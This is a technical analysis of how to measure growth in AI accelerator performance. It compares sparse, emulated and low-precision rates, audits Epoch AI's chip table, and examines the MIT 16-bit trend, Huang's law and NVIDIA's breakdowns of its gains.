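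| Generation | FP32, vector | FP32, matrix | FP64, vector | FP64, matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100) | 67 TFLOP/s | 67 TFLOP/s | 34 TFLOP/s | 67 TFLOP/s |
| Blackwell | 80 TFLOP/s | 227 TFLOP/s, emulated | 40 TFLOP/s | 150 TFLOP/s, emulated |
| Rubin | 130 TFLOP/s | 400 TFLOP/s, emulated | 33 TFLOP/s | 200 TFLOP/s, emulated |

An emulated rate, unlike a sparse rate, counts only results that the chip produces. NVIDIA reports that FP32 emulation on Blackwell made the matrix products in a weather-forecasting library 2.4 times as fast. But emulated rates apply only to matrix multiplication and depend on software as well as circuits. If emulation counts, FP32 matrix performance rises sixfold from Hopper to Rubin, while FP32 vector performance only doubles. With emulation, FP64 matrix performance triples, while FP64 vector performance falls slightly. Emulated rates therefore need a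 separate series.

Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* advertises nearly three times the compute per pod (a cluster of about 9,000 linked chips) for the TPU 8t as for Ironwood, the previous generation, but the two figures use different number formats. An Ironwood pod's 42.5 exaFLOP/s is 4.6 PFLOP/s per chip, and the TPU 8t's FP4 rate per chip is 2.7 times that. Gupta and Mugazambi write that FP4, which is new in the TPU 8t, doubles the throughput of the matrix unit. If Ironwood's figure is an 8-bit rate, the gain per chip at equal precision is only about 1.4-fold.

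| Chip | Headline rate | What the rate counts | Dense 16-bit matrix rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Rubin | 50 PFLOP/s | FP4 with sparsity | 4 PFLOP/s |
| AMD MI455X | 40.3 PFLOP/s | FP4, dense | 5 PFLOP/s |
| Google TPU 8t | 12.6 PFLOP/s | FP4 | not given at announcement |

### An audit of Epoch AI's table

The same checks work on published datasets. Epoch AI publishes a table of chip rates alongside its estimate of 36% annual growth in 16-bit performance. One column holds FP16 rates and another holds 16-bit matrix rates. By Epoch AI's own definition, the FP16 column is for operations outside the matrix units. Dividing its entries by the FP32 vector rates shows that it mixes two kinds of figure:

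| Chip and release year in the table | FP16 entry | FP32 entry | Ratio | Likely meaning of the FP16 entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA T4 (2018) | 65 TFLOP/s | 8.1 TFLOP/s | 8 | matrix |
| NVIDIA A100 (2020) | 78 TFLOP/s | 19.5 TFLOP/s | 4 | vector |
| AMD MI250X (2021) | 380 TFLOP/s | 48 TFLOP/s | 8 | matrix |
| NVIDIA H100 SXM (2022) | 130 TFLOP/s | 67 TFLOP/s | 2 | vector |
| NVIDIA H100 PCIe (2022) | 200 TFLOP/s | 51 TFLOP/s | 4 | vector, but inconsistent with the SXM entry |
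| AMD MI300X (2023) | 1,300 TFLOP/s | 160 TFLOP/s | 8 | matrix |
| NVIDIA B200 (2024) | 2,200 TFLOP/s | 62 TFLOP/s | 35 | matrix |
| NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra (2025) | 2,500 TFLOP/s | 80 TFLOP/s | 31 | matrix |

Eight chips, including the MI250X, MI300X, B200 and Blackwell Ultra, have the same figure in the FP16 and matrix columns. The 1,300 TFLOP/s listed for the MI300X cannot be its vector rate, because AMD's newer MI355X runs FP16 at only 157 TFLOP/s on its vector units.

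The FP16 column lists vector rates for most of NVIDIA's older chips and matrix rates for several of the newest, so a line through it would be too steep. From the A100 to the B200, the column rises 28-fold, a doubling every 0.8 years. Comparing the matrix rates of both chips gives a sevenfold rise and a doubling every 1.4 years. The T4 makes the line less steep because its entry is a matrix rate near the start of the series.

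The two H100 entries contain a different error. The column lists 200 TFLOP/s for the PCIe version and 130 for the SXM version, although the SXM version has more active units and a higher power limit. If both entries were right, the same circuits would run FP16 at four times the FP32 rate in the PCIe version but at twice the rate in the SXM version. The PCIe entry should be about 100 TFLOP/s if the SXM ratio is right.

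Some chips also appear many times. Of the 84 entries in the FP16 column, ten are versions of the V100 that differ mainly in memory size and form factor. Seven are versions of the A100, including the A800, which NVIDIA made for export to China with slower connections between chips, and six are versions of the P100. Together, these three designs make up more than a quarter of the column. The repeats give 2016 to 2020 extra weight in a fit and make the estimate look more certain than it is.

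The release dates follow no single convention. One A100 entry is dated March 1, 2020, and another May 14. Using the earlier date lengthens the A100-to-H100 doubling time from 1.4 to 1.5 years. The B200's date, March 18, 2024, is the day NVIDIA announced the chip. Ten chips are dated January 1, which suggests that only the year was known.

Epoch AI does not state which of these entries it used in the fit, or whether it merged the columns or removed repeats. The effect on the published 36% is unknown until someone recomputes it. The column of matrix rates is the better starting point for that, because it has the same kind of figure for the A100, the H100 and the B200. Chips released before matrix units existed would still need their vector rates, and the T4's figure would have to be moved into the matrix column.

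### Checklist for one comparable number

1. Start from the maker's latest specification for a single accelerator, and save a copy with its date.
2. Take the dense rate. Halve a sparse rate only if a footnote gives that ratio.
3. Use the matrix rate if the chip has matrix units, and check it against the FP32 vector rate.
4. Rebuild the peak from the number of units, the operations per cycle and the boost clock.
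5. Keep one version of each chip, in the same form factor across generations where possible.
6. Date every chip by first availability, and leave out those that have not shipped.
7. Flag inferred values, and keep emulated rates in a separate series.

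## Choosing which chips to count

Even when all the performance figures are dense 16-bit rates, the estimated growth rate depends on which chips are included in the fit. In one column of Epoch AI's chip data, changing only the selection of chips shortens the doubling time from 2.5 years to 1.5.

### Four ways to select chips

| Chips counted | Question the trend answers | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
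| Every accelerator released | How fast does the typical new product improve? | A changing mix of products alters the slope |
| Chips used for notable models | How fast did the hardware behind AI research improve? | Better purchasing looks like better technology |
| The best chip at each date | How fast does the limit for a single chip rise? | Few data points, and a rare chip can set the record |
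| Chips weighted by sales | How fast does the average chip sold improve? | Makers rarely publish sales |

*AI and ML Accelerator Survey and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2022) has one of the broadest selections. It includes commercial accelerators with public performance and power figures, from a battery-powered chip that draws at most 30 milliwatts to datacenter systems. But it omits some chips that the same company had since surpassed, so a trend fitted to one edition of the survey would miss some early data.

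For the 2022 estimate based on machine-learning GPUs, Epoch AI collected 42 GPU models from 75 papers on milestone AI systems and found 26 of them in its dataset. The newest were among the most powerful GPUs of their time, while the older ones were closer to average. This supports Epoch AI's view that better purchasing explains part of the faster trend.

Del Sozzo and colleagues defined each year's best chip as the release with the highest average of its FP16, FP32 and FP64 peaks, counting only chips whose price they could find. A year's best release can be slower than an older chip still on sale. For example, Intel's top datacenter GPU of 2024, the Flex 170V, was slower than its Max 1550 from 2023. Using the fastest chip released to date for each year avoids such dips.

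Restricting the MIT sample to the best chips raised the estimated growth in 16-bit performance from 62% to 69% a year. In Epoch AI's 2022 analysis of FP32, by contrast, top GPUs improved more slowly than GPUs as a whole. However, its main text defines the top GPU of each month as the one with the most performance per dollar, while an appendix caption refers to the most performance, so the sample may not have consisted of the fastest GPUs.

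Weighting by sales means multiplying each chip's peak performance by the number sold, adding up the results and dividing by the total number sold. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales dataset covers the flagship chips of NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. Nearly all the figures are estimates, and those for NVIDIA and AMD are derived from reported revenue. Epoch AI has the most confidence in its numbers for NVIDIA and the least in those for Amazon's Trainium.

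Weights based on sales can change within months. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, the B300 (Blackwell Ultra) brought in most of NVIDIA's AI revenue in January 2026, five months after its release, while the H100's share had fallen below 10%. If new chips cost more than old ones, their share of revenue is higher than their share of units sold, so a weighted average needs to use unit sales.

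### How a changing mix flattens the line

Suppose three vendors each double their chips' performance every two years, but two of them enter the market late and start lower. The numbers are invented:

| Vendor | 2016 | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
| B | – | – | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| C | – | – | – | 100 | 200 |

A log-linear fit to vendor A alone gives a doubling time of 2.0 years. Adding vendor B lengthens it to 2.7 years, and adding vendor C as well lengthens it to 3.8 years, even though no vendor's progress has slowed. This composition effect occurs because the late entrants lower the recent end of the fitted line but not the early end. Fitting one shared slope with a separate starting level for each vendor recovers the correct 2.0 years, as does fitting only the best chip of each year.

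Epoch AI's column of 16-bit matrix rates has the same pattern. It contains 13 entries from before 2020, all from NVIDIA or Google, and 46 later ones from eleven makers. The 14 entries dated 2023 range from 51 to 1,300 TFLOP/s, and five of them are slower than the V100 from 2017. The following log-linear fits use the column's rates and dates as Epoch AI lists them, including repeated versions of the same chip:

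| Selection from the column | Data points | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| All entries | 59 | 2.5 years |
| NVIDIA datacenter products | 34 | 2.3 years |
| V100, A100, H100 and Blackwell Ultra | 4 | 1.8 years |
| Highest rate so far at the end of each year, 2017 to 2025 | 9 | 1.5 years |

The fit to all entries gives growth of 33% a year, close to Epoch AI's published 36%. Removing other makers' chips and NVIDIA's consumer cards shortens the doubling time only slightly, because NVIDIA's own range has also become more varied, with low-power cards and chips for export to China alongside its flagships since 2022.

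Del Sozzo and colleagues give two reasons why their 16-bit growth rate is so much higher than Epoch AI's. They say that Epoch AI's sample gives a lot of weight to seldom-used devices, and that Epoch AI analyses vector and matrix rates separately, while they join them into one series that goes back to 2007. In Epoch AI's data, the performance of NVIDIA's datacenter products alone has doubled every 2.3 years since 2017, which is still far from the 1.43 years that Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate. The choice of maker therefore probably explains less of the gap than the joined series does.

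The MIT sample also gives every chip equal weight, regardless of how many units NVIDIA sold. Its 102 entries include 16 models from the A100's generation, four of which are identified only by a board code such as PG506-207.

### Chips that don't fit the main trend

Including consumer graphics cards raises the recent end of an FP32 trend but lowers the recent end of a 16-bit one. NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming card, has an FP32 vector peak of 83 TFLOP/s, compared with 67 for the H100 released at the same time. Its 16-bit matrix peak is only 330 TFLOP/s, a third of the H100's. From the RTX 2080 Ti in 2018 to the RTX 4090 in 2022, the 16-bit matrix peak tripled, doubling every 2.5 years. That trend is relevant to people who train small models on their own machines, but not to forecasts of the largest training runs.

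**Inference chips.** Some accelerators mainly run trained models, and their makers often design them for low power. NVIDIA's T4 from 2018 and L4 from 2023 both draw about 70 watts. Their peak 16-bit matrix performance nearly doubled in those five years, from 65 to 120 TFLOP/s. That gain came without an increase in power, whereas NVIDIA's flagships have gained speed partly by using more power.

**TPUs.** The 16-bit peak of Google's chips rose from 45 TFLOP/s for the TPU v2 in 2017 to 920 for the v6e in 2024, doubling every 1.6 years. Starting a year later, with the v3, gives a doubling time of 2.0 years. Google also splits some generations into two chips. In 2023 it released the v5p at 460 TFLOP/s and the v5e at 200, which is slower than the v4 from 2021. A series meant to track Google's fastest chips should use the faster chip of each generation.

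**Export-limited chips.** US export rules have limited the peak performance of some chips. The rules define a chip's total processing performance as its dense peak in TFLOP/s or TOP/s multiplied by the number of bits in the format, using the format that gives the highest result. The January 2025 rules controlled chips that scored 4,800 or more, and could also control lower-scoring chips if their performance per unit of area was high enough. The H100 scores about 15,800. NVIDIA designed the H20 mainly for export, with a 16-bit peak of about 150 TFLOP/s and a score of about 2,400.

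The H20, released in November 2023, is half as fast as the A100 from 2020, so including it lowers the trend for reasons unrelated to technical progress. Its peak performance also understates its usefulness. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, note that its high memory bandwidth lets it roughly match the H100 in some inference work. The A800 and H800, NVIDIA's earlier export versions, kept the full 16-bit rate, so they duplicate the A100 and H100 in a trend of peak performance.

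The best available chip also depends on the buyer's country because of export rules. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that NVIDIA's best chip scored 23.6 times as high as the best it could export under the January 2025 rules. The ratio fell to 3.54 when the United States agreed in December 2025 to allow sales of the H200 to approved customers.

**Chinese accelerators.** In Epoch AI's table, Huawei's Ascend 910B, dated March 2022, has a 16-bit matrix peak of 380 TFLOP/s, and the Ascend 920, dated October 2025, has 900. This implies a doubling every 2.8 years. Biren's BR100, dated August 2022, has a listed peak of 1,000 TFLOP/s, slightly above that of the H100, which was released a month later. The frontier for that month depends on whether a listed specification is enough for a chip to count. An unweighted fit also counts a Huawei chip as much as an NVIDIA one, although Del Sozzo and colleagues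 cite an estimate that Huawei's production capacity in 2025 was about 5% of NVIDIA's.

### The lead between NVIDIA and AMD

Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the top datacenter GPUs of NVIDIA, AMD and Intel for each year since 2017. In 2017, NVIDIA had just introduced tensor cores, and its 16-bit peak was 5.1 times AMD's. AMD added matrix units in 2020 and Intel did in 2022. By 2025, AMD's peak was 1.12 times NVIDIA's.

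The gap didn't narrow steadily in the years between. Most rates in the table below come from Epoch AI's data. The AMD figure for 2017 is calculated from the 5.1-fold gap, and the NVIDIA figure for 2025 is the highest 16-bit rate in the MIT dataset. The MI355X's rate is the dense one from the press tables discussed earlier.

| Year | NVIDIA | AMD | AMD relative to NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | V100, 125 TFLOP/s | MI25, about 25 TFLOP/s | 0.2 |
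| 2021 | A100, 312 TFLOP/s | MI250X, 380 TFLOP/s | 1.2 |
| 2023 | H100, 990 TFLOP/s | MI300X, 1,300 TFLOP/s | 1.3 |
| 2024 | B200, 2,200 TFLOP/s | MI325X, 1,300 TFLOP/s | 0.6 |
| 2025 | B300, 2,250 TFLOP/s | MI355X, 2,500 TFLOP/s | 1.1 |

AMD's lead in 2025 depends on the source for NVIDIA's rate. Epoch AI lists 2,500 TFLOP/s for both the B300 and Blackwell Ultra, which would make the two companies equal. In 2026 AMD is ahead again on specifications, with about 5,000 TFLOP/s for the MI455X and 4,000 for NVIDIA's Rubin.

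From 2017 to 2025, AMD's peak performance rose 100-fold, doubling every 1.2 years, and NVIDIA's rose 18-fold, doubling every 1.9 years. The frontier across both makers rose only 20-fold, so it also doubled about every 1.9 years. AMD could grow faster than the frontier because it started far behind, and much of its extra growth came from its one-time move to matrix units. From 2021, when both makers had these units, AMD's peak doubled every 1.5 years and NVIDIA's every 1.4.

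A leading company's performance can also grow more slowly than the frontier. If the comparison ends in 2023, when AMD was ahead, NVIDIA's doubling time is 2.0 years and the frontier's is 1.8. All these figures use only the first and last years. The fit to each year-end record gave 1.5 years because the record hardly moved from 2017 to 2019 or from 2024 to 2025, but rose steeply from 2019 to 2024.

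The ranking also depends on the number format. In 2025, NVIDIA's peak performance was 7 times AMD's in FP32 (counting TF32 on the matrix units as FP32), but AMD's was 63 times NVIDIA's in FP64. A frontier across vendors is therefore meaningful only for a single format, and in older formats it may reflect one company's choice to keep supporting them.

### Faster estimates from supercomputers and servers

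Pilz and colleagues selected supercomputers rather than individual chips, and found a growth rate close to the frontier's. They assembled data on 500 AI supercomputers and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest in 16-bit arithmetic when they began operating, between January 2019 and March 2025. Peak performance per chip in these systems grew 1.6× a year (90% confidence interval 1.5× to 1.7×), doubling every 1.5 years (1.3 to 1.7).

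For comparison, they cite growth of 1.38× a year in FP16 and 1.28× in FP32 for AI chips in general. They say the rates differ because leading supercomputers mostly use leading chips. The supercomputer trend also depends on how quickly owners adopt new hardware, since each system is dated by when it started, not when its chips came out. The V100 made up more than 90% of installed performance from 2019 to 2021. The A100 had become the most common chip by 2023, and the H100 made up more than half of the total by July 2024.

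The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and less than 4% of Google's TPUs, so the result mostly describes NVIDIA's flagships. The dataset also includes at least one doubtful case, China's Sunway OceanLight. Pilz and colleagues were unsure whether its processors count as AI chips, because they mainly serve as CPUs. The system has more than 100,000 of these processors, so it can rank among the fastest supercomputers even with a low rate per chip.

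In *AI and Memory Wall*, Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) found still faster growth, with the peak performance of server hardware tripling every two years over the previous two decades. That is 73% a year, or a doubling every 1.26 years, and a 60,000-fold rise over 20 years. Their baseline is a system with the R10000, a general-purpose processor from the 1990s, because researchers had used it to report the computation needed to train LeNet-5, an early image-recognition network from 1998.

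This estimate is hard to compare with a trend in accelerators because it covers a long period that includes the move from CPUs to GPUs. Gholami and colleagues also credit the switch from FP32 to FP16 with a more than tenfold gain. Dividing the 60,000-fold rise by ten lengthens the doubling time to 1.6 years. The 3× figure summarizes well how much faster neural-network hardware has become since LeNet-5, but part of that gain came from one-time changes.

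### Dies, packages, watts and silicon area

A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. A package holds one or more dies and their memory, and makers usually sell it as one GPU. NVIDIA's flagships had one large die until the Blackwell generation. Blackwell's B200 has two, joined by a fast connection so that they work as a single GPU. The dense 16-bit peak rose 2.2-fold, from 990 TFLOP/s on the H100 to 2,200 on the B200, but the peak per die rose only 1.1-fold, to 1,100.

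NVIDIA has named its racks sometimes by the number of packages and sometimes by the number of dies. The Blackwell NVL72 rack has 72 packages of two dies each. The Rubin rack also has 72 packages and 144 dies, but NVIDIA announced it in March 2025 as the NVL144. By its launch in January 2026, NVIDIA had renamed it the NVL72. Dividing the Rubin rack's performance by the number in its name would give half as much performance per chip under the earlier name as under the later one.

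NVIDIA made multi-die products before Blackwell. Del Sozzo and colleagues list four older boards with several dies, including the K80 from 2014, and count each board as one GPU, as they do Blackwell. The K80 had a higher FP32 peak than the previous year's K40 (8.1 TFLOP/s versus 5.0), but each of its two dies was slower than the K40's single die. The K80's two dies communicated through a relatively slow switch on the board, so the case for counting them as one chip is weaker than for Blackwell.

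The next table compares the flagships by four measures. It uses power limits of 300, 400, 700 and 1,000 watts and NVIDIA's die areas of 815, 826 and 814 mm² for the first three chips. For each of the B200's dies, it uses an assumed area of about 858 mm², the largest that current lithography machines can print in one exposure. Smaller dies would make the B200's last figure slightly higher.

| Chip | TFLOP/s per package | TFLOP/s per die | TFLOP/s per watt | TFLOP/s per mm² |
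|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 125 | 125 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| A100 | 312 | 312 | 0.8 | 0.38 |
| H100 | 990 | 990 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| B200 | 2,200 | 1,100 | 2.2 | 1.3 |

From the V100 to the H100, performance per package, per die and per unit of area all rose about eightfold, because the dies stayed almost the same size. Performance per watt rose 3.4-fold. From the H100 to the B200, performance per watt rose 1.6-fold, but performance per unit of area hardly increased. TSMC makes the H100 and B200 with versions of the same manufacturing process, so most of the B200's gain per package came from using twice as much silicon.

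Blackwell's second die adds one doubling to any trend that counts packages. From the A100 in 2020 to Blackwell Ultra in 2025, the 16-bit peak of a package doubled three times and that of a single die doubled twice, so the doubling time is 1.8 years for packages and 2.6 years for dies. Rubin also has two dies, so its 1.6-fold gain over Blackwell Ultra is the same per package and per die. To get another doubling by adding dies, NVIDIA would have to put four of similar size in a package.

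Published trends in performance per watt also depend on which hardware is counted. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit performance per watt grew 55% a year for each year's best NVIDIA chip. The power rating of these chips grew 8.6% a year, from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 in 2025. Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* covers leading GPUs and TPUs from several makers. In 16-bit matrix arithmetic, Meta's MTIA reached up to 2.1 TFLOP/s per watt, compared with 1.4 for the much faster H100, so the most efficient chips are not always the fastest. Pilz and colleagues found growth of 34% a year for entire supercomputers, including cooling and other equipment.

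The right unit depends on what limits computing capacity in the forecast. For a datacenter with a fixed power supply, performance per watt determines how much capacity it can hold. If the limit is the number of wafers that TSMC can process, performance per unit of chip area matters more. The trend in performance per package suits a forecast that starts from the number of GPUs a developer will buy, but only if past and future GPUs are both counted by package.

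## Handling changes in number format

In 2016, the shortest floating-point format on NVIDIA's flagship chip had 16 bits. By 2024 it had four. A trend across these years needs a rule for which of a chip's rates to use, and no other choice changes the doubling time as much. Researchers and chip makers use three rules:

- The fixed-format rule, which Epoch AI follows, compares chips in one format on one type of circuit.
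- The fixed-length rule, which the MIT researchers follow, keeps the number of bits constant but takes the fastest circuit each chip has.
- The lowest-precision rule, which underlies Huang's law, takes the shortest format each chip supports.

Applying each rule to the same two NVIDIA flagships gives very different answers:

| Rule | P100 (2016) | Blackwell Ultra (2025) | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
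| Fixed format: FP32 on vector units | 11 TFLOP/s | 80 TFLOP/s | 7-fold | 3.3 years |
| Fixed length: 16 bits on the fastest unit | 21 TFLOP/s | 2,500 TFLOP/s | 120-fold | 1.4 years |
| Lowest precision: FP16, then FP4 | 21 TFLOP/s | 14,000 TFLOP/s | 670-fold | 1.0 years |

All these rates are for dense computation. The FP4 rate is Del Sozzo and colleagues' figure for the B300, and the others come from Epoch AI's data. Applying the fixed-format rule to FP16 on matrix units gives a faster trend, with a doubling time of 1.9 years, but that series can only start with the V100 in 2017.

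### The MIT study

Del Sozzo and colleagues collected specifications for 102 NVIDIA datacenter GPUs, from the C870 (2007), with a peak of 0.35 TFLOP/s, to the B300 (2025). They left out consumer and workstation cards because graphics features make comparison harder and because they expected new designs to appear first in expensive chips. They took technical figures from NVIDIA's documents where possible and from online databases otherwise.

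The researchers made two substitutions to combine these chips into a single 16-bit series. NVIDIA's GPUs had no FP16 circuits before 2016 and could only emulate 16-bit arithmetic in software, so the researchers used the FP32 rate for older chips. For chips with matrix units, they used the matrix rate instead of the vector rate. They did not add the two rates because a chip cannot reach both peaks at once. The 32-bit series switches to matrix units in 2020, when the A100 introduced the TF32 format.

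| Arithmetic | Chips | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense | all | 62% | 1.43 years |
| 16-bit, sparse where supported | all | 73% | 1.27 years |
| 32-bit, dense | all | 51% | 1.67 years |
| 32-bit, sparse where supported | all | 61% | 1.46 years |
| 16-bit, dense | best of each year | 69% | 1.32 years |
| 32-bit, dense | best of each year | 58% | 1.5 years |
| 64-bit | chips with many FP64 vector units | 40% | 2.05 years |
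| 64-bit | chips with few FP64 vector units | 20% | 3.79 years |

The 32-bit series includes TF32, which has only 19 bits. Del Sozzo and colleagues treat TF32 and FP32 as the same format for simplicity, but the A100 reaches 156 TFLOP/s in TF32 and 19.5 in FP32. From the C870 to Blackwell Ultra, FP32 performance on vector units rose about 230-fold, doubling every 2.3 years. If the series instead ends with the B300's TF32 rate of 1,125 TFLOP/s, the rise is 3,200-fold and the doubling time is 1.5 years.

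The study has no FP8 or FP4 series. The researchers reasoned that halving the number of bits usually doubles the rate of the matrix units, so the 16-bit trend would also describe shorter formats. They note one exception, the B300, whose FP4 rate is 3.1 times its FP8 rate.

### Why the MIT and Epoch AI rates differ

The MIT growth rates are far above Epoch AI's, at 62% against 36% for 16-bit arithmetic and 51% against 28% for 32-bit. Del Sozzo and colleagues also describe some earlier 16-bit estimates as up to 37 percentage points below their own. That gap seems to come from comparing their sparse rate of 73% with Epoch AI's dense rate of 36%, whereas the gap between the two dense rates is 26 points.

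The MIT researchers also defend combining vector and matrix rates. Both kinds of circuit share limited space on the chip, so a designer can give up some of one to fit more of the other. The B300, for example, has few FP64 vector units, and the researchers presume that NVIDIA used the space for lower-precision arithmetic. A trend based only on vector units would show the performance lost in such a trade without the matrix performance gained.

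Epoch AI analyzed the formats separately because FP32 performance had grown steadily for nearly two decades, roughly in line with Moore's law, and new formats added further gains. Its 2023 study found an average gain over FP32 of 5-fold for TF32 and 18-fold for four-bit integers, and equated the gains from lower precision with three to nine years of ordinary progress. At a doubling every 2.3 years, 5-fold and 18-fold gains would take 5.3 and 9.6 years. Some of the gains came from matrix instructions, data compression and simpler data paths, which arrived at about the same time as the shorter number formats.

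The MIT series better shows what developers gained by adopting each new circuit as it appeared. It is a weaker guide to future growth because the switch from vector to matrix units can happen only once.

### How a one-time step becomes a growth rate

The 16-bit series grew unevenly across three periods. The rates below follow the MIT substitutions, which use FP32 rates for the C870 and M40. The doubling times are based on calendar years.

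| Period | Chips | Peak | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 to 2015 | C870 to M40 | 0.35 to 6.8 TFLOP/s | 19-fold | 1.9 years |
| 2015 to 2017 | M40 to V100 | 6.8 to 125 TFLOP/s | 18-fold | 0.5 years |
| 2017 to 2025 | V100 to B300 | 125 to 2,250 TFLOP/s | 18-fold | 1.9 years |
| 2007 to 2025 | C870 to B300 | 0.35 to 2,250 TFLOP/s | 6,400-fold | 1.4 years |

Performance grew as much in the two years around the introduction of FP16 circuits and matrix units as in the eight years before or the eight years after. If the middle period started from the two-die M60, which was faster than the M40, the first doubling time would fall to 1.7 years, but the pattern would be the same.

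A log-linear fit has only one slope, so it spreads such a step over the whole period. Suppose chips appear at even intervals over L years, and performance jumps by a factor S after a fraction p of that time. The fitted slope is then:

fitted slope = true slope + 6p(1 − p) × ln S / L

The slopes are yearly changes in the natural logarithm of performance, so the doubling time is ln 2 divided by the slope. The extra term is largest when the step comes halfway through the period, where it equals 1.5 × ln S / L, or 1.5 times what the step adds to the average growth between the first and last chips.

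If performance doubles every 2.3 years and also jumps eightfold halfway through an 18-year period, the jump adds 0.173 to the true slope of 0.301, for a fitted slope of 0.475. This corresponds to growth of 61% a year and a doubling time of 1.46 years, almost the same as the MIT result of 62% and 1.43 years. The match is partly luck, since real releases are unevenly spaced and the advantage of matrix units has grown since 2017. But a single jump of realistic size is enough to raise the fitted growth rate from Epoch AI's figure to about MIT's.

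The formula also predicts the effect of sparsity reasonably well. Sparsity doubled the listed matrix rates starting in 2020, and adding that increase to the dense 16-bit trend gives a doubling time of 1.31 years, close to the 1.27 years that Del Sozzo and colleagues found.

Adding a term for the type of circuit separates the step from the trend:

ln(performance) = a + b × date + c × M

M is 1 for chips with a matrix rate and 0 for the others. The coefficient b then measures growth within each type of circuit, and e^c is the factor by which performance steps up with matrix circuits. This assumes that both types improve equally fast. Fitting only matrix rates from 2017 onward avoids the assumption but covers fewer years.

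One reason to leave the steps in is that they have kept arriving. NVIDIA added FP16 circuits in 2016, matrix units in 2017, sparsity and TF32 in 2020, FP8 in 2022, and FP4 and a second die in 2024. If a new step arrives every two or three years, a trend without them will underestimate the performance of future chips. This holds only if designers can keep finding steps of similar size. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that growth will continue at the rates they measured, because shorter formats and multi-die chips may soon bring diminishing returns.

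### Huang's law

Huang's law, named after NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is the claim that the company's GPUs improve much faster than Moore's law would predict. The claimed pace has risen. In 2018, Huang said that GPUs had become 25 times as fast in five years, which is a doubling every 1.1 years. NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law* reported a 1,000-fold gain in AI inference on a single GPU over a decade, or a doubling every year. At the Computex trade show in 2024, Huang presented a 1,000-fold gain over eight years.

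One comparison across number formats starts with the P100's 19 TFLOP/s in FP16 and ends with the B200's 20,000 TFLOP/s in FP4 with sparsity. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that this is growth of 138% a year, or a doubling time of 0.8 years. They object that the comparison rests on only five chips or generations and mixes formats that cannot do the same work.

A 1,000-fold gain is about ten doublings. The sparse FP4 rate of 20,000 TFLOP/s implies a dense one of 10,000, and Epoch AI lists 2,500 TFLOP/s of dense 16-bit arithmetic for the same GPU in NVIDIA's GB200 systems. The next table removes one source of growth at a time:

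| Source removed | Factor | Growth left over eight years | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1,050-fold | 0.8 years |
| Sparsity | 2 | 530-fold | 0.9 years |
| Shorter format, 16 bits to 4 | 4 | 130-fold | 1.1 years |
| Move from vector to matrix units | 4 | 33-fold | 1.6 years |
| Second die | 2 | 16-fold | 2.0 years |

The factor for matrix units is the V100's 16-bit matrix rate of 125 TFLOP/s divided by its vector rate of 31. Sparsity and shorter formats account for three of the ten doublings, and matrix units and the second die account for another three. The remaining four doublings in eight years match the pace of Moore's law, the prediction that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

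With sparsity and format changes removed, Huang's comparison gives a doubling time of 1.1 years, still shorter than the MIT estimate of 1.43 years. Both include the gain from the move to matrix units, but it is spread over eight years in Huang's comparison and 18 in the MIT series.

NVIDIA presented the 1,000-fold gain in a decade as progress in inference, where the shorter format is often a real improvement. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a four-bit version of NVIDIA's language model scored at most 2.5 percentage points lower than the 16-bit version on five benchmarks of agent tasks, and it scored higher on one of the five. Huang's law is most misleading when it is used to measure training hardware or to make forecasts.

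### NVIDIA's own breakdown

Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, has published two breakdowns of the company's gains in inference. Both start with the K20X from 2012, which reached 3.94 TFLOP/s in FP32. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) ends with the H100, at 4,000 TFLOP/s in sparse FP8, and *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024) ends with the B200, at 20,000 TFLOP/s in sparse FP4.

| Source of gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
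|---|---|---|
| Number representation | 16 | 32 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| Die size | – | 2 |
| Product | 1,000 | 4,800 |

Dally rounds the second product to 5,000, which is a doubling every year for 12 years. In both breakdowns the manufacturing process contributes little more than one doubling, so nearly all the growth comes from design choices.

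The factor of 16 for number representation is larger than the fourfold reduction in length from 32 bits to eight, probably because a multiplier's size grows roughly with the square of the numbers' length. The multiplier has to combine every digit of one number with every digit of the other. In Dally's figures, an 8-bit integer multiplication takes about a fifteenth of the energy and a twelfth of the chip area of a 32-bit one.

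The Next Platform, a trade publication, divides the same 1,000-fold gain differently. It attributes a factor of 4 to precision, 100 to architecture, and 2.5 to manufacturing and clock speed. The two accounts agree on the total and on manufacturing, so they differ in how much of the benefit of smaller multipliers they credit to the number format. The doubling time would be 1.25 years with a factor of 4 removed from the trend, and 1.7 years with a factor of 16 removed.

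"Complex instructions", such as the matrix instructions of tensor cores, do more arithmetic at a time. Dally estimates that fetching and decoding an instruction and its inputs takes about 30 picojoules, 20 times the 1.5 picojoules used by a single FP16 multiply-add. A matrix instruction uses 110 picojoules for arithmetic and has the same overhead. Most of the gain from complex instructions has already been made, because eliminating the remaining overhead would save at most about a fifth of the energy.

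### Why formats cannot keep getting shorter

Number formats shrank from 16 bits in 2016 to four in 2024, or by half every four years. At that pace they would reach a single bit in 2032. Four bits allow only 16 patterns. NVIDIA's FP4 uses one bit for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the digits, so its positive values are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Two bits would allow four patterns, and one bit would allow two. Even if developers could use such formats and each halving doubled the rate, the two remaining halvings would raise it only by a factor of 4.

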